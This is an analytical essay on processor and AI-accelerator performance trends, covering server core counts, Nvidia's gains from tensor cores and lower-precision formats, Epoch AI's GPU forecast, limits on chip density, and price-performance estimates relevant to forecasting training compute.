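Server chips did not end up with half their cores switched off. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, had objected within months that designers need not accept such "dark" cores. One way to avoid them is to run all the cores more slowly, so a power limit lowers the clock speed whenever all the cores are busy. The 18-core Intel Xeon E5-2699 v3, listed by SPEC (2014), has a rated clock speed of 2.3 GHz and can rise to 3.6 GHz when power allows. AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, released ten years later, has almost the same speeds, 2.25 and 3.7 GHz.

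AMD's 64-core EPYC of 2019 is a reasonable test of the 8-nanometre projection. The match is loose, because its cores were made on a process called 7 nanometres and such names no longer correspond to a measured feature. All 64 cores can work at once within 225 watts. In the model, the best number of ordinary cores at 8 nanometres was typically below 64. But AMD's chip has a larger power budget than the model assumed, and it is built for servers, which run many unrelated programs at once. For a single program with limited parallelism, the forecast of poor returns from extra cores has held up better than the forecast that much of the chip would have to stay switched off.

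### A ten-year projection for server processors

For a processor that runs many independent jobs, the projection is simple:

> growth in throughput = growth per core × growth in the number of cores

A cautious forecaster in 2014 could have projected a server chip's total throughput by multiplying growth in the speed of one core by growth in the number of cores. For the speed of one core, the forecaster could have used the National Research Council's twofold gain per decade. Server chips had gone from two cores in 2005 to 18 in 2014, an increase of 28% a year. At that rate, the number of cores would grow 11.5x over ten years, to about 207 in 2024, and total throughput would grow 23x.

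The result depends heavily on the starting point for the core count. Intel was already selling four-core server chips in late 2006, and counting from there, the number of cores grows only about 7x per decade and total throughput 14x. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook gives single-core growth rates of 3.5% and 9% a year, which a forecaster in 2014 did not yet have. If the core count grows 11.5-fold, those rates would raise total throughput 16x and 27x, respectively.

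SPEC's "rate" test allows a check against real servers. It runs many copies of each program at once and measures how much work the whole computer completes. Because the copies are independent, Amdahl's law hardly affects the score. This is the most favourable kind of work for a chip with many cores.

In 2014, a Dell server with two 18-core Xeons scored 1,320, according to SPEC (2014). That score is from the 2006 version of the test, but newer chips have scores only on the 2017 version, so comparing them requires a conversion. A slightly later Intel chip, the Xeon E5-2699A v4, has results on both. A Dell server with this chip scored 1,820 on the old test, according to SPEC (2017), and WikiChip's *Property:spec/specrate2017 int base* lists scores of 162 and 164 on the new one. WikiChip doesn't state the number of chips, but the scores only make sense for two, since a single chip would have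 to do more work per core than a desktop chip on the same list with a much higher clock speed. Scaling 1,320 by the same ratio gives the 2014 server about 118 points on the new test.

AMD launched the 192-core EPYC 9965 in October 2024. A server with two of these chips has a published score of about 3,000. The table compares the two chip models, using list prices at launch.

| | Xeon E5-2699 v3, 2014 | EPYC 9965, 2024 | Change |
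|---|---|---|---|
| Cores per chip | 18 | 192 | 10.7x |
| Score of a two-chip server | about 118 | about 3,000 | 25x |
| Score per core | 3.3 | 7.8 | 2.4x |
| Rated power per chip | 145 W | 500 W | 3.4x |
| Price per chip | $4,115 | $14,813 | 3.6x |
| Score per watt | 0.41 | 3.0 | 7.4x |
| Score per $1,000 | 14 | 101 | 7.1x |

Throughput per chip grew 25-fold, close to the 23-fold growth that the cautious method would have given. Some of that agreement is luck, because the starting point matters so much. The conversion between the tests is also based on only one pair of results and could easily be off by 10% or more.

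Another server gives a rough check on the growth per core. SPEC's *Huawei KunLun 9016 (Intel Xeon E7-8890 v4)* (2018) describes a computer with 384 cores across 16 Intel chips. It scored 1,250 on the 2017 test. Two of AMD's chips also have 384 cores in total and score 2.4 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates AMD's advantage, because coordinating 16 chips adds overhead, but it needs no conversion between tests.

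The choice of AMD chip has a limited effect on this comparison. The 192-core model uses a compact version of AMD's core. A related model with 128 full-size cores scored about 2,720 at launch, 23 times the 2014 result. It has 7 times as many cores as the Xeon, but each does about 3.2 times as much work. As with other SPEC scores, part of that gain comes from faster memory and better compilers.

The 32x growth projected from Moore's doubling time was about 25% higher than the actual growth in throughput per chip, and the 102x projected from House's was four times the actual growth. Compared with Moore's rate, more cores made up for most of the lost growth in single-core speed for this kind of work.

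They did so partly because each chip uses more power and costs more. Hill and Marty wrote in 2017 that repeatedly doubling power would be uneconomical for any use of computers, but the power of the largest server chips nearly doubled twice between 2014 and 2024. AMD also builds its processor from many pieces of silicon in one package, which lets it use more silicon and spreads the heat over a larger area. The dark silicon study had held both area and power fixed.

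For a buyer with a fixed supply of electricity, throughput grew 7.4-fold, or 22% a year. The study's cautious estimate for highly parallel work, 6.3x over ten years, implies a similar 20% a year, but for an earlier decade. For a buyer with a fixed budget for processors, throughput grew 7.1-fold, or a little over 9-fold after adjusting for general inflation, so both buyers' gains were well below 32x.

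A conservative projection for the ten years after 2024 should therefore start from about 7x at constant power and price, rather than 25x. Repeating the 25x gain in the same way would take a chip with about 2,000 cores that draws 1,700 watts and costs more than $50,000. A forecaster who expects buyers to accept such a chip can use the higher figure, but most of the gap between the two figures comes from higher power and price rather than better technology.

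## How AI chips kept raising their throughput

The throughput of the largest server processors grew about 25-fold over a decade, while the speed of Nvidia's AI chips grew about a thousandfold between 2012 and 2022, by Nvidia's own count. Both kinds of chip faced the same limits on power and clock speed. AI chips gained more partly because their designers could make several one-time changes, so a forecaster has to separate the gains from those changes from the gains that can continue.

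### Matrix multiplication and GPU cores

Neural networks multiply tables of numbers called matrices. To get one entry of the product, a computer takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds up the results. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices gives a product with about 17 million entries, and each entry takes 4,096 multiplications and nearly as many additions. Thousands of units can compute entries at the same time, so it matters little that each unit is slow.

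Each number in the tables is used in 4,096 multiplications, so the chip can fetch it once and reuse it. When the tables have more than about 10 million entries in total, the arithmetic takes much longer than reading the numbers from memory, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* by the research institute Epoch AI.

Matrix multiplication also has almost no branches to predict, so the units can be very simple. An ordinary core spends nearly all its energy finding, ordering and predicting instructions. In the conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave the example of a phone-class processor in which an instruction takes about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes 0.032 picojoules. A GPU leaves out most of the machinery for handling instructions and fills the space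 with arithmetic units.

Nvidia calls the basic arithmetic unit on its GPUs a CUDA core. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, which count as two operations. CUDA cores are grouped into streaming multiprocessors (SMs). An SM fetches one instruction, and many of its CUDA cores carry it out at once on different numbers, so the SM is the closest thing on a GPU to an ordinary core. Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100, has 16,896 CUDA cores but only 132 SMs, fewer than the 192 cores of AMD's server processor.

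In 2017, Nvidia added a second kind of unit, the tensor core, which multiplies small matrices directly. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions in one cycle. Later versions handle larger matrices.

### From P100 to Rubin

The table lists Nvidia's largest data-center chips from 2016 onward, using the company's published specifications. Speeds are peak figures for 16-bit numbers in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. The P100 had no tensor cores, so its figures are for its CUDA cores. The B200's clock speed is calculated from its peak speed, and its silicon area is an estimate.

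| Chip | Speed at 16 bits | Clock (GHz) | SMs | Operations per SM per cycle | Transistors (billions) | Silicon (mm²) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 1.48 | 56 | 256 | 15 | 610 | 300 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 1.53 | 80 | 1,024 | 21 | 815 | 300 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 1.41 | 108 | 2,048 | 54 | 826 | 400 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1.83 | 132 | 4,096 | 80 | 814 | 700 |
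| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 1.85 | 148 | 8,192 | 208 | about 1,600 | 1,000 |
| **Change, P100 to B200** | **106x** | **1.25x** | **2.6x** | **32x** | **14x** | **2.6x** | **3.3x** |

A chip's total throughput is its clock speed times its number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) times the operations each SM does per cycle. Clock speed rose only 25% in eight years, about as little as in ordinary processors, so nearly all the growth came from doing more operations per cycle. Designers used transistors, silicon and power to get those gains, so these shouldn't be multiplied in as separate factors.

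The 106-fold gain is also the product of a 2.6-fold increase in silicon area, a roughly 5-fold increase in transistors per square millimetre, and a roughly 8-fold increase in speed per transistor. Speed per transistor rose more than fourfold in the single year between the P100 and the V100, mainly because Nvidia added tensor cores. Over the next seven years, it rose only 1.8-fold, while the number of transistors grew nearly tenfold.

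AMD's chips had a similar jump when AMD added its own matrix units in 2020, a switch that a company can make only once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD's best chip was 5.1 times slower than Nvidia's at 16 bits in 2017 but 12% faster by 2025.

The number of tensor cores in a chip doesn't reliably predict its speed. The B200 has 592 and the V100 has 640, but each of the B200's cores does 16 times as many operations per cycle. A forecast based only on the number of cores would have missed the entire increase in throughput.

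Silicon area had almost stopped growing by 2017 because the machines that print chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once, a maximum called the reticle limit. Nvidia designs in spare units and switches off faulty ones so that it can still sell flawed chips. The H100's silicon therefore holds 18,432 CUDA cores, of which at most 16,896 are enabled. Nvidia got past the reticle limit by building Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 from two pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia says the link between the dies in Blackwell Ultra, a later version, carries 10 terabytes per second, so software can treat the pair as one GPU.

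Rubin, Blackwell's successor in 2026, has 336 billion transistors. Nvidia gives its 16-bit speed as about 4,000 TFLOP/s, or 1.8 times the B200's. Rubin has 1.5 times as many SMs and a somewhat faster clock, but each SM does no more 16-bit operations per cycle than Blackwell's. The fivefold gain over Blackwell that Nvidia advertises is for running trained models with 4-bit numbers.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain, split by cause

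Dally's 2023 talk compared the K20X of 2012, which ran at 3.94 TFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, with the H100, which reaches about 4,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. He split the gain into four factors. Dally (2026), in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to Blackwell and 4-bit numbers, which raised the total gain to 5,000-fold. He gave no separate figure for more complex instructions in this breakdown, so the table's figure for them is the total gain divided by the other factors.

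| Source of the gain | 2012 to 2022 | 2012 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16x | 32x |
| More arithmetic per instruction | 12.5x | about 13x |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5x | 3x |
| Skipping zeros | 2x | 2x |
| Two dies per chip | none | 2x |
| **Total** | **1,000x** | **about 5,000x** |

Better manufacturing, which people usually have in mind when they cite Moore's law, accounts for only a 2.5x gain. Dally measured it by performance per watt, and both versions imply growth of about 10% a year. Dally said the spacing of the metal wires had shrunk by a factor of slightly less than three between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre processes, although their names suggest a sevenfold reduction.

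Neither breakdown has a separate factor for power, though the K20X drew 235 watts and the H100 draws 700. The gain per watt is therefore closer to 340x than 1,000x. This makes the factors a rough attribution, and they come from a company with an interest in making its engineering look good. They also describe peak speeds, not how much faster real training runs became.

#### Fewer bits per number

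A floating-point number uses one bit for its sign, some for its size and the rest for its digits. The common 16-bit format has 5 bits for size and 10 for digits. A circuit that multiplies two numbers has to combine every digit of one with every digit of the other, so the energy and chip area it needs rise roughly with the square of the number of digits. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and a 16-bit one takes 1.1. The 16-bit multiplier also takes up about a fifth of the area of the 32-bit one.

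Using numbers with fewer bits shrinks a chip's multipliers more than its other parts. Halving the bits in a number roughly halves the energy needed to move it, and cuts the energy of an addition by less than that of a multiplication. In practice, each halving has roughly doubled a chip's peak speed.

Designers have halved the number of bits used for each number three times since 2012, from 32 to 16, 8 and then 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, makes up for some of the lost precision by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor. That factor takes 8 bits, so the format uses about 4.5 bits per number. Dally said its accuracy was comparable to that of a 6-bit format.

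Below 4 bits, only two halvings remain, to 2-bit numbers with four possible values and then to 1-bit numbers with two. Even if 1-bit numbers worked for everything, the usual doubling per halving would raise peak speed only fourfold, a one-time gain equal to less than five years of growth at a rate that doubles speed every 2.3 years. Dally listed other number systems as a research direction, including one that stores logarithms. A 4-bit logarithmic format would have a maximum rounding error of 9%, compared with 13% for a similar floating-point format. This improves accuracy at a given number of bits but doesn't add any more halvings.

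Developers don't always use the format with the fewest bits. Training often needs more precision than running a finished model, because it adds up many small adjustments, and rounding can wipe them out. The companies that Nvidia lists as using NVFP4 in production use it to run finished models. A forecast of training compute should therefore use a chip's throughput in the format that developers train in, which may have two or four times as many bits as the format behind the chip's headline figure.

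Designers have also shifted chip space from high-precision to low-precision arithmetic. Peak speed with 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need, was highest in Nvidia's H100 and has fallen since. Nvidia's B300 (Blackwell Ultra) runs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, whereas halving the number of bits usually only doubles the speed. Once the 64-bit units are nearly gone, designers can free little more space this way.

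#### More arithmetic per instruction

Even a GPU uses energy to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. Dally put this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction. For an instruction that did one 16-bit multiplication and one addition, the arithmetic used only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead accounted for 95% of the energy.

The tensor core's first instruction did 128 operations, which used 110 picojoules. The overhead was still about 30 picojoules, but that was only about a fifth of the total energy, and about a sixth in an 8-bit version. This is why tensor cores made such a difference. Nvidia can't repeat the gain because overhead is now such a small share of the energy. Dally said it is about 11% in current GPUs, so eliminating it completely would let a chip do only about 12% more arithmetic with the same energy.

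#### Skipping zeros

Many of the numbers in a trained neural network are close to zero, and developers can often set them to exactly zero without much loss of accuracy. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip some of these zeros, a feature called sparsity support. It requires at least two zeros in every group of four numbers and makes the chip run twice as fast.

Many models don't have zeros in this pattern, and training one that does takes extra work. The factor of two therefore appears on data sheets more often than in real training runs. Designers could gain somewhat more by extending the method to other numbers in the calculation or skipping a larger share of them, but only if models still work well with each change.

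#### More dies and more power

After joining two dies in one chip, a maker can go on to join four or eight. Dally admitted that with Blackwell "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two dies as one GPU. A buyer could also double throughput by buying two single-die chips. Joining the dies speeds up communication between them, but it doesn't halve the silicon or electricity that each operation needs.

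The power that AI chips draw has grown along with the amount of silicon in them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power draw of Nvidia's best chip rose 8.6% a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. This growth can continue as long as data centers can power and cool such chips and buyers will pay for them.

### Growth at a fixed number format

An analyst can exclude the effect of changing formats by comparing chips' speeds at the same number of bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) did this for 47 chips used in notable AI experiments between 2010 and 2023. Their peak 32-bit speed, excluding tensor cores, doubled every 2.3 years. Speed grew at nearly the same rate in a larger set of 1,948 GPUs, most of them for graphics, although the typical chip in that set was slower.

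In 2023, Epoch AI had too few chips with 16-bit tensor cores to fit a trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that in Epoch's later data, 16-bit throughput grew 36% a year, which means it doubled about every 2.3 years.

Switching to number formats with fewer bits also raised throughput. In the 2023 analysis, chips were on average about 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers on their tensor cores than with 32-bit numbers on their ordinary units, 13 times faster with 8-bit integers, and 18 times faster with 4-bit integers. A factor of 8 is three doublings, or about seven years of growth at the 32-bit trend, so a chart that switches from 32-bit to 16-bit partway includes a jump of that size. For the H100, the 16-bit gain is larger, about 15-fold.

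Del Sozzo and colleagues found faster growth than Epoch AI did. In their study of 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. They give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI's data cover about 170 devices, some rarely used, from several makers, and Epoch AI fits separate trends for tensor cores and ordinary units. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two in one trend because both compete for space on the same chip.

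That choice accurately shows what buyers of Nvidia chips gained, but it includes the one-time jump from tensor cores in the growth rate. The 16-bit trend uses 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit units, so it also includes the gain from halving the number of bits once. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trend will continue at the same pace.

The fastest growth rate comes from "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt credits the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name. A version that Nvidia presented in 2024 shows a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 on Blackwell. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the second is for 4-bit numbers, half of them zero. At 16 bits throughout, the gain was about 106-fold, so changes in format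 and sparsity account for the remaining factor of nine.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's law, with changing formats and sparsity | 0.8 years | about 5,800x |
| Nvidia data-center GPUs at 16 bits, with tensor cores from 2017 | 1.43 years | 127x |
| Epoch AI, fixed format and type of unit | 2.3 years | 20x |

Comparing only chips with tensor cores helps show which rate might last, because it excludes gains from changing the number format or type of unit. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose 18-fold in seven years, doubling about every 1.7 years, which is still faster than Epoch AI's trend. But power more than tripled over the same period, and the silicon area doubled. Speed per watt rose only 5.4-fold, doubling every 2.9 years. Epoch AI found almost the same doubling time, 3.0 years, for the energy efficiency of AI chips at 32 bits.

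The projected speed of one chip at a fixed number format depends on how much power the chip may draw. A doubling every 2.3 years gives 20x over a decade, assuming chips keep getting larger and using more power. At constant power, a doubling every 2.9 years gives about 11x. Even 11x may be too high, because part of the past efficiency gain came from larger tensor cores, which spread overhead over more arithmetic, and little overhead remains.

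### Epoch's forecast from core counts and transistor size

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate when GPU performance might stop growing. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, they projected the number of cores in GPUs and the size of their transistors, and asked when each would reach a physical limit.

Their data covered 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They started with 21 features that might predict speed and dropped those with a weak link to speed, no steady trend over time, or no clear way of increasing it. Six remained: the number of cores, the process size, the GPU's clock speed, and its memory's size, clock speed and bandwidth.

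The number of cores alone explained 93.6% of the variation in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding process size raised this to 95.0%, and using all six features raised it to 96.8%. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu kept only the first two, because a statistical test that penalizes complexity favoured the simpler model. Their fitted equation is

> log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

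where speed is in FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, without tensor cores, and process size is in nanometres. Doubling the number of cores, in the GPU makers' sense, raises speed by a factor of 1.9, and halving the process size raises it by 1.3. These coefficients don't show the separate effect of each cause, because chips with smaller transistors usually have more cores.

In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. The forecast extends both trends until they reach a limit:

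- **Transistor size.** Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took 0.7 nanometres as a hard limit, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom. Because heat or electrons leaking through thin barriers could stop progress earlier, they used a range of limits, mostly below 3 nanometres.
- **Transistors per core.** After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by making each one simpler. The simplest cores in the data had about 600,000 transistors each, and those on GPUs used for AI had at least about 2.4 million. The model assumes that designers can't go far below these numbers without losing speed.

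In the median of 1,000 simulations with different limits and growth rates for the best GPUs, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Across the simulations, progress ends roughly between 2027 and 2035, at a speed between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s).

Applying the same method to the typical GPU instead of the best one gave a later end to growth, between 2032 and 2044, and a higher ceiling of up to 5,000 TFLOP/s. But a typical chip can't have a higher physical limit than the best one. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered this version an overestimate, because typical GPUs had been improving faster as they caught up with the best. The difference shows how sensitive the ceiling is to the growth rates in the model.

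The report also converts the ceiling into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming that a GPU runs for three years. This seems to be a mistake. A GPU running at 10^14 FLOP/s completes about 10^22 operations in three years, so the figure is the total for one GPU, before dividing by its price. For a GPU that costs $1,000 or more, the number of operations per dollar is at least a thousand times smaller.

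#### How the forecast compares with current chips

A fair comparison has to use 32-bit speed without tensor cores. By that measure, Nvidia's RTX 3090 graphics card, released in 2020, has a peak of 36 TFLOP/s, and the RTX 5090, released in early 2025, has a peak of 105 TFLOP/s. So far, then, peak speed has doubled every 2.8 years, close to the model's prediction of 2.7 years for the best GPUs.

About a third of the gain came from clock speed, which the model leaves out. Clock speed rose by about 40% from one card to the other, from 1.7 to 2.4 GHz, while the number of cores doubled. Power also rose, from 350 to 575 watts. With the RTX 5090's 21,760 cores and 5-nanometre-class process, the fitted equation gives only about 60 TFLOP/s.

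The lower end of the predicted ceiling, 100 TFLOP/s, was too low. The RTX 5090 already slightly exceeds it, and Nvidia lists Rubin at 130 TFLOP/s. The upper end, 1,000 TFLOP/s, is still nearly eight times Rubin's throughput. At the model's growth rate, GPUs would reach it in about eight years, around 2034.

But 32-bit speed without tensor cores is now a poor measure of an AI chip's performance. Between the H100 and the B200, it rose by less than a fifth, from 67 TFLOP/s to between 75 and 80, while 16-bit speed on tensor cores more than doubled. Designers used the additional transistors for the operations AI developers wanted to speed up. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply to the 16-bit or 4-bit speeds in announcements, and a chip that exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits doesn't refute the forecast.

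The model also leaves out chips with several layers of circuits, very different kinds of computer, and any direct limit from heat. It treats larger chips as mostly a result of having more cores. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu argued that larger chips would not improve speed per dollar much anyway, which is often the more important quantity for forecasts of training compute.

A bigger problem is that the model uses process names to measure size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu recognized that the names don't correspond to any one dimension, but found that they had closely tracked the smallest part of a transistor. Wire spacing has shrunk much more slowly, according to Dally's figures. If the sizes in the names keep shrinking faster than the features, the model will reach its atomic limit while real chips still have room to improve. The model is therefore more reliable in predicting that transistor scaling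 will run out than in predicting when progress will end.

### How much denser chips can get

Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a better measure of how much further chips can improve than process names. Epoch AI cites a 2021 argument that manufacturers could still raise density 20- to 100-fold. The higher figure depends on stacking layers of circuits without losing too much space to wiring and power supply. A 20-fold gain would be a little over four doublings, enough for about nine years at the rate of Moore's law.

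Chip density has grown much more slowly than that since 2021. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, introduced its 3-nanometre process for commercial products in 2023. By late 2025, the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than the best 5-nanometre chips of 2020 and 2021. A doubling every two years would have made them at least four times denser.

On-chip memory has improved even less. Caches take up a large part of many chips, and the memory cells in them have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC and Intel both claim 38 million bits per square millimetre for their newest processes, less than 20% above the previous level. If half of a chip is memory that shrinks by a sixth and the other half shrinks by a third, the whole chip shrinks by only a quarter.

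The industry's roadmap has also moved its projected date for an 8-nanometre half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip) from 2028 to 2033. It attributes the delay partly to other ways of improving chips, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the silicon, which saves space without making any feature smaller. Joining several dies in one package also reduces the need for smaller features. The delay could therefore mean that shrinking features is getting too difficult, or that manufacturers have found cheaper ways to get the same result.

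The evidence so far fits a slowdown better than either a sudden stop or a continuation of Moore's law. Manufacturers can still make chips denser, but the optimistic case relies heavily on stacking circuits in layers, and nobody has yet shown that this works for large, hot AI processors at a reasonable cost. AI chips adopt new processes later than phone chips, so Rubin could still gain from moving to 3 nanometres in 2026. After that, unless density growth speeds up again, most of the growth in speed per chip at a fixed format will have to come from more silicon and more power.

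## How much computing a dollar buys

A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much gives a developer with a fixed budget no more computing. If future growth in chip speed comes largely from extra silicon, which buyers have to pay for, a forecast based on speed per chip will overstate how much computing developers can afford. Many forecasts therefore use price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat it as the function that converts a training budget into a number of operations.

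### Choices in the measurement

The basic calculation of computing per dollar divides a chip's peak speed by its price. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. Its 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOP/s then gives 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If the chip runs for two years, each dollar buys at most 2.4 × 10^18 operations, before accounting for utilization and running costs. Analysts get different levels and growth rates depending on which price and speed they use.

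A GPU's release price often differs from what shops later charge. Asya Bergal collected both prices in *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting. At release prices, the cost of 32-bit computing speed fell at a rate of tenfold in about 12.5 years. At shop prices from 2011 to 2020, it fell more slowly, at a rate of tenfold in about 17 years. Shop prices usually drift down after release, but they rose in 2017, probably because cryptocurrency miners were buying GPUs. Companies that buy thousands of AI chips negotiate privately and may pay neither price.

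Rental prices can give a very different estimate of how much computing a dollar buys. AI Impacts found that cloud computing in 2015 seemed to cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of getting the same computation. In its 2023 hardware study, Epoch AI spread each chip's release price over two years of use. For chips that customers could only rent, it took Google's cloud price and subtracted an assumed profit margin of 40%. Another Epoch AI analysis divided the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so its price per GPU includes the equipment that connects the chips.

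The number format can change which chip is the best value. In the 2023 study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value with 4-bit integers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit speeds throughout, which makes old and new chips comparable but leaves out most of what AI developers now pay for.

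In Epoch AI's latest series, the computing a dollar buys grows 49% a year after adjusting for inflation and 45% a year without the adjustment. Over ten years, that compounds to growth of 54x and 41x, respectively. A forecaster who projects budgets in dollars not adjusted for inflation should use the lower rate.

Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners as the price of those chips. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. An outside buyer would probably pay more than Google does and get a smaller advantage.

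### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Coverage | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, long-run series | Mostly CPUs, since the 1940s | 2.3 years | 35% | 20x |
| Bergal for AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs at 32 bits, to early 2020 | 4.4 years | 17% | 4.8x |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs at 32 bits, 2006 to 2021 | 2.46 years | 33% | 17x |
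| Epoch AI, across chips | Leading data-center GPUs | 2.2 years | 37% | 23x |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 24 AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 49% | 54x |

The long-run series averages over periods with very different growth rates, so its average doubling time of 2.3 years matches later GPU estimates partly by coincidence. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, but only tenfold every 10 to 16 years in the most recent six to eight years. The growth rate also depends on the unit. Since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold every five years, and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years. Grace (2017) suspected that records of past growth disagree partly because analysts convert badly between such measures.

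Bergal's doubling time of 4.4 years comes from a later restatement by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu. That equals a tenfold gain in 14.7 years, about midway between her results for release prices and shop prices. AI Impacts preferred the shop-price figure, a tenfold gain in 17 years, or a doubling every 5.1 years and less than a fourfold gain per decade.

Bergal's estimate for 32-bit speed, which works out to 4x over a decade, is low partly because designers were giving more of each chip to 16-bit arithmetic at the time. For ordinary 16-bit operations, she found a tenfold gain in about 10 years. For the combined multiply-and-add operations that tensor cores perform, she found a tenfold gain in about five years, or 100x if extended over a decade. She cautioned that the two faster rates may reflect a one-time shift of chip space towards 16-bit arithmetic.

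Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), used a much larger dataset and reported how precise each estimate was.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at 32 bits | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Those with 16-bit speeds | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 |
| Those common in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
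| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |

The third row, which looks the most relevant to AI, includes only 26 GPUs, and its interval runs from 9x to 90x over ten years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that part of this trend came from researchers switching to better GPUs, and they preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years. The last row is closest to what Bergal measured, since she also followed the best deals. Her release-price result is a doubling every 3.8 years, so following the best deals instead of typical GPUs explains some of the gap between the two studies.

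The 37% trend across chips uses the server prices described above. An early version, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), gave a lower rate, which would yield 14x over ten years. These estimates count each chip model once, however many units people buy.

### Epoch AI's spending-weighted estimate

Epoch AI's newest series measures what buyers got for their money in each quarter:

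> performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Both sums run over all 24 chips, so a chip that accounts for half the spending has half the weight. Performance here means bit-operations per second, or operations per second times the bits in each number. A 16-bit operation counts as 16, for example. A chip that runs twice as fast with half the bits gets the same score, so growth in this unit is not directly comparable with growth in a 16-bit series.

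The average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The table shows the average for selected quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's sales data, as a multiple of the value for an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | none | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | none | 0.98 |
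| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.33 |

Until mid-2024, most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200, whose price barely fell. Another 10% of spending in the second quarter of 2024 went to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China under US export limits. It delivered only about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100. Average computing per dollar then more than doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, and it almost stopped rising once most of them had switched.

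The 49% is the slope of a line through these twelve quarters. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%, or from 22x to 159x over ten years. That interval reflects the scatter of past quarters, which include only one big change of chip generation, so the interval is a weak guide to the size of the next one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% in November 2026, but the underlying sales data end before Nvidia's Rubin chips went on sale.

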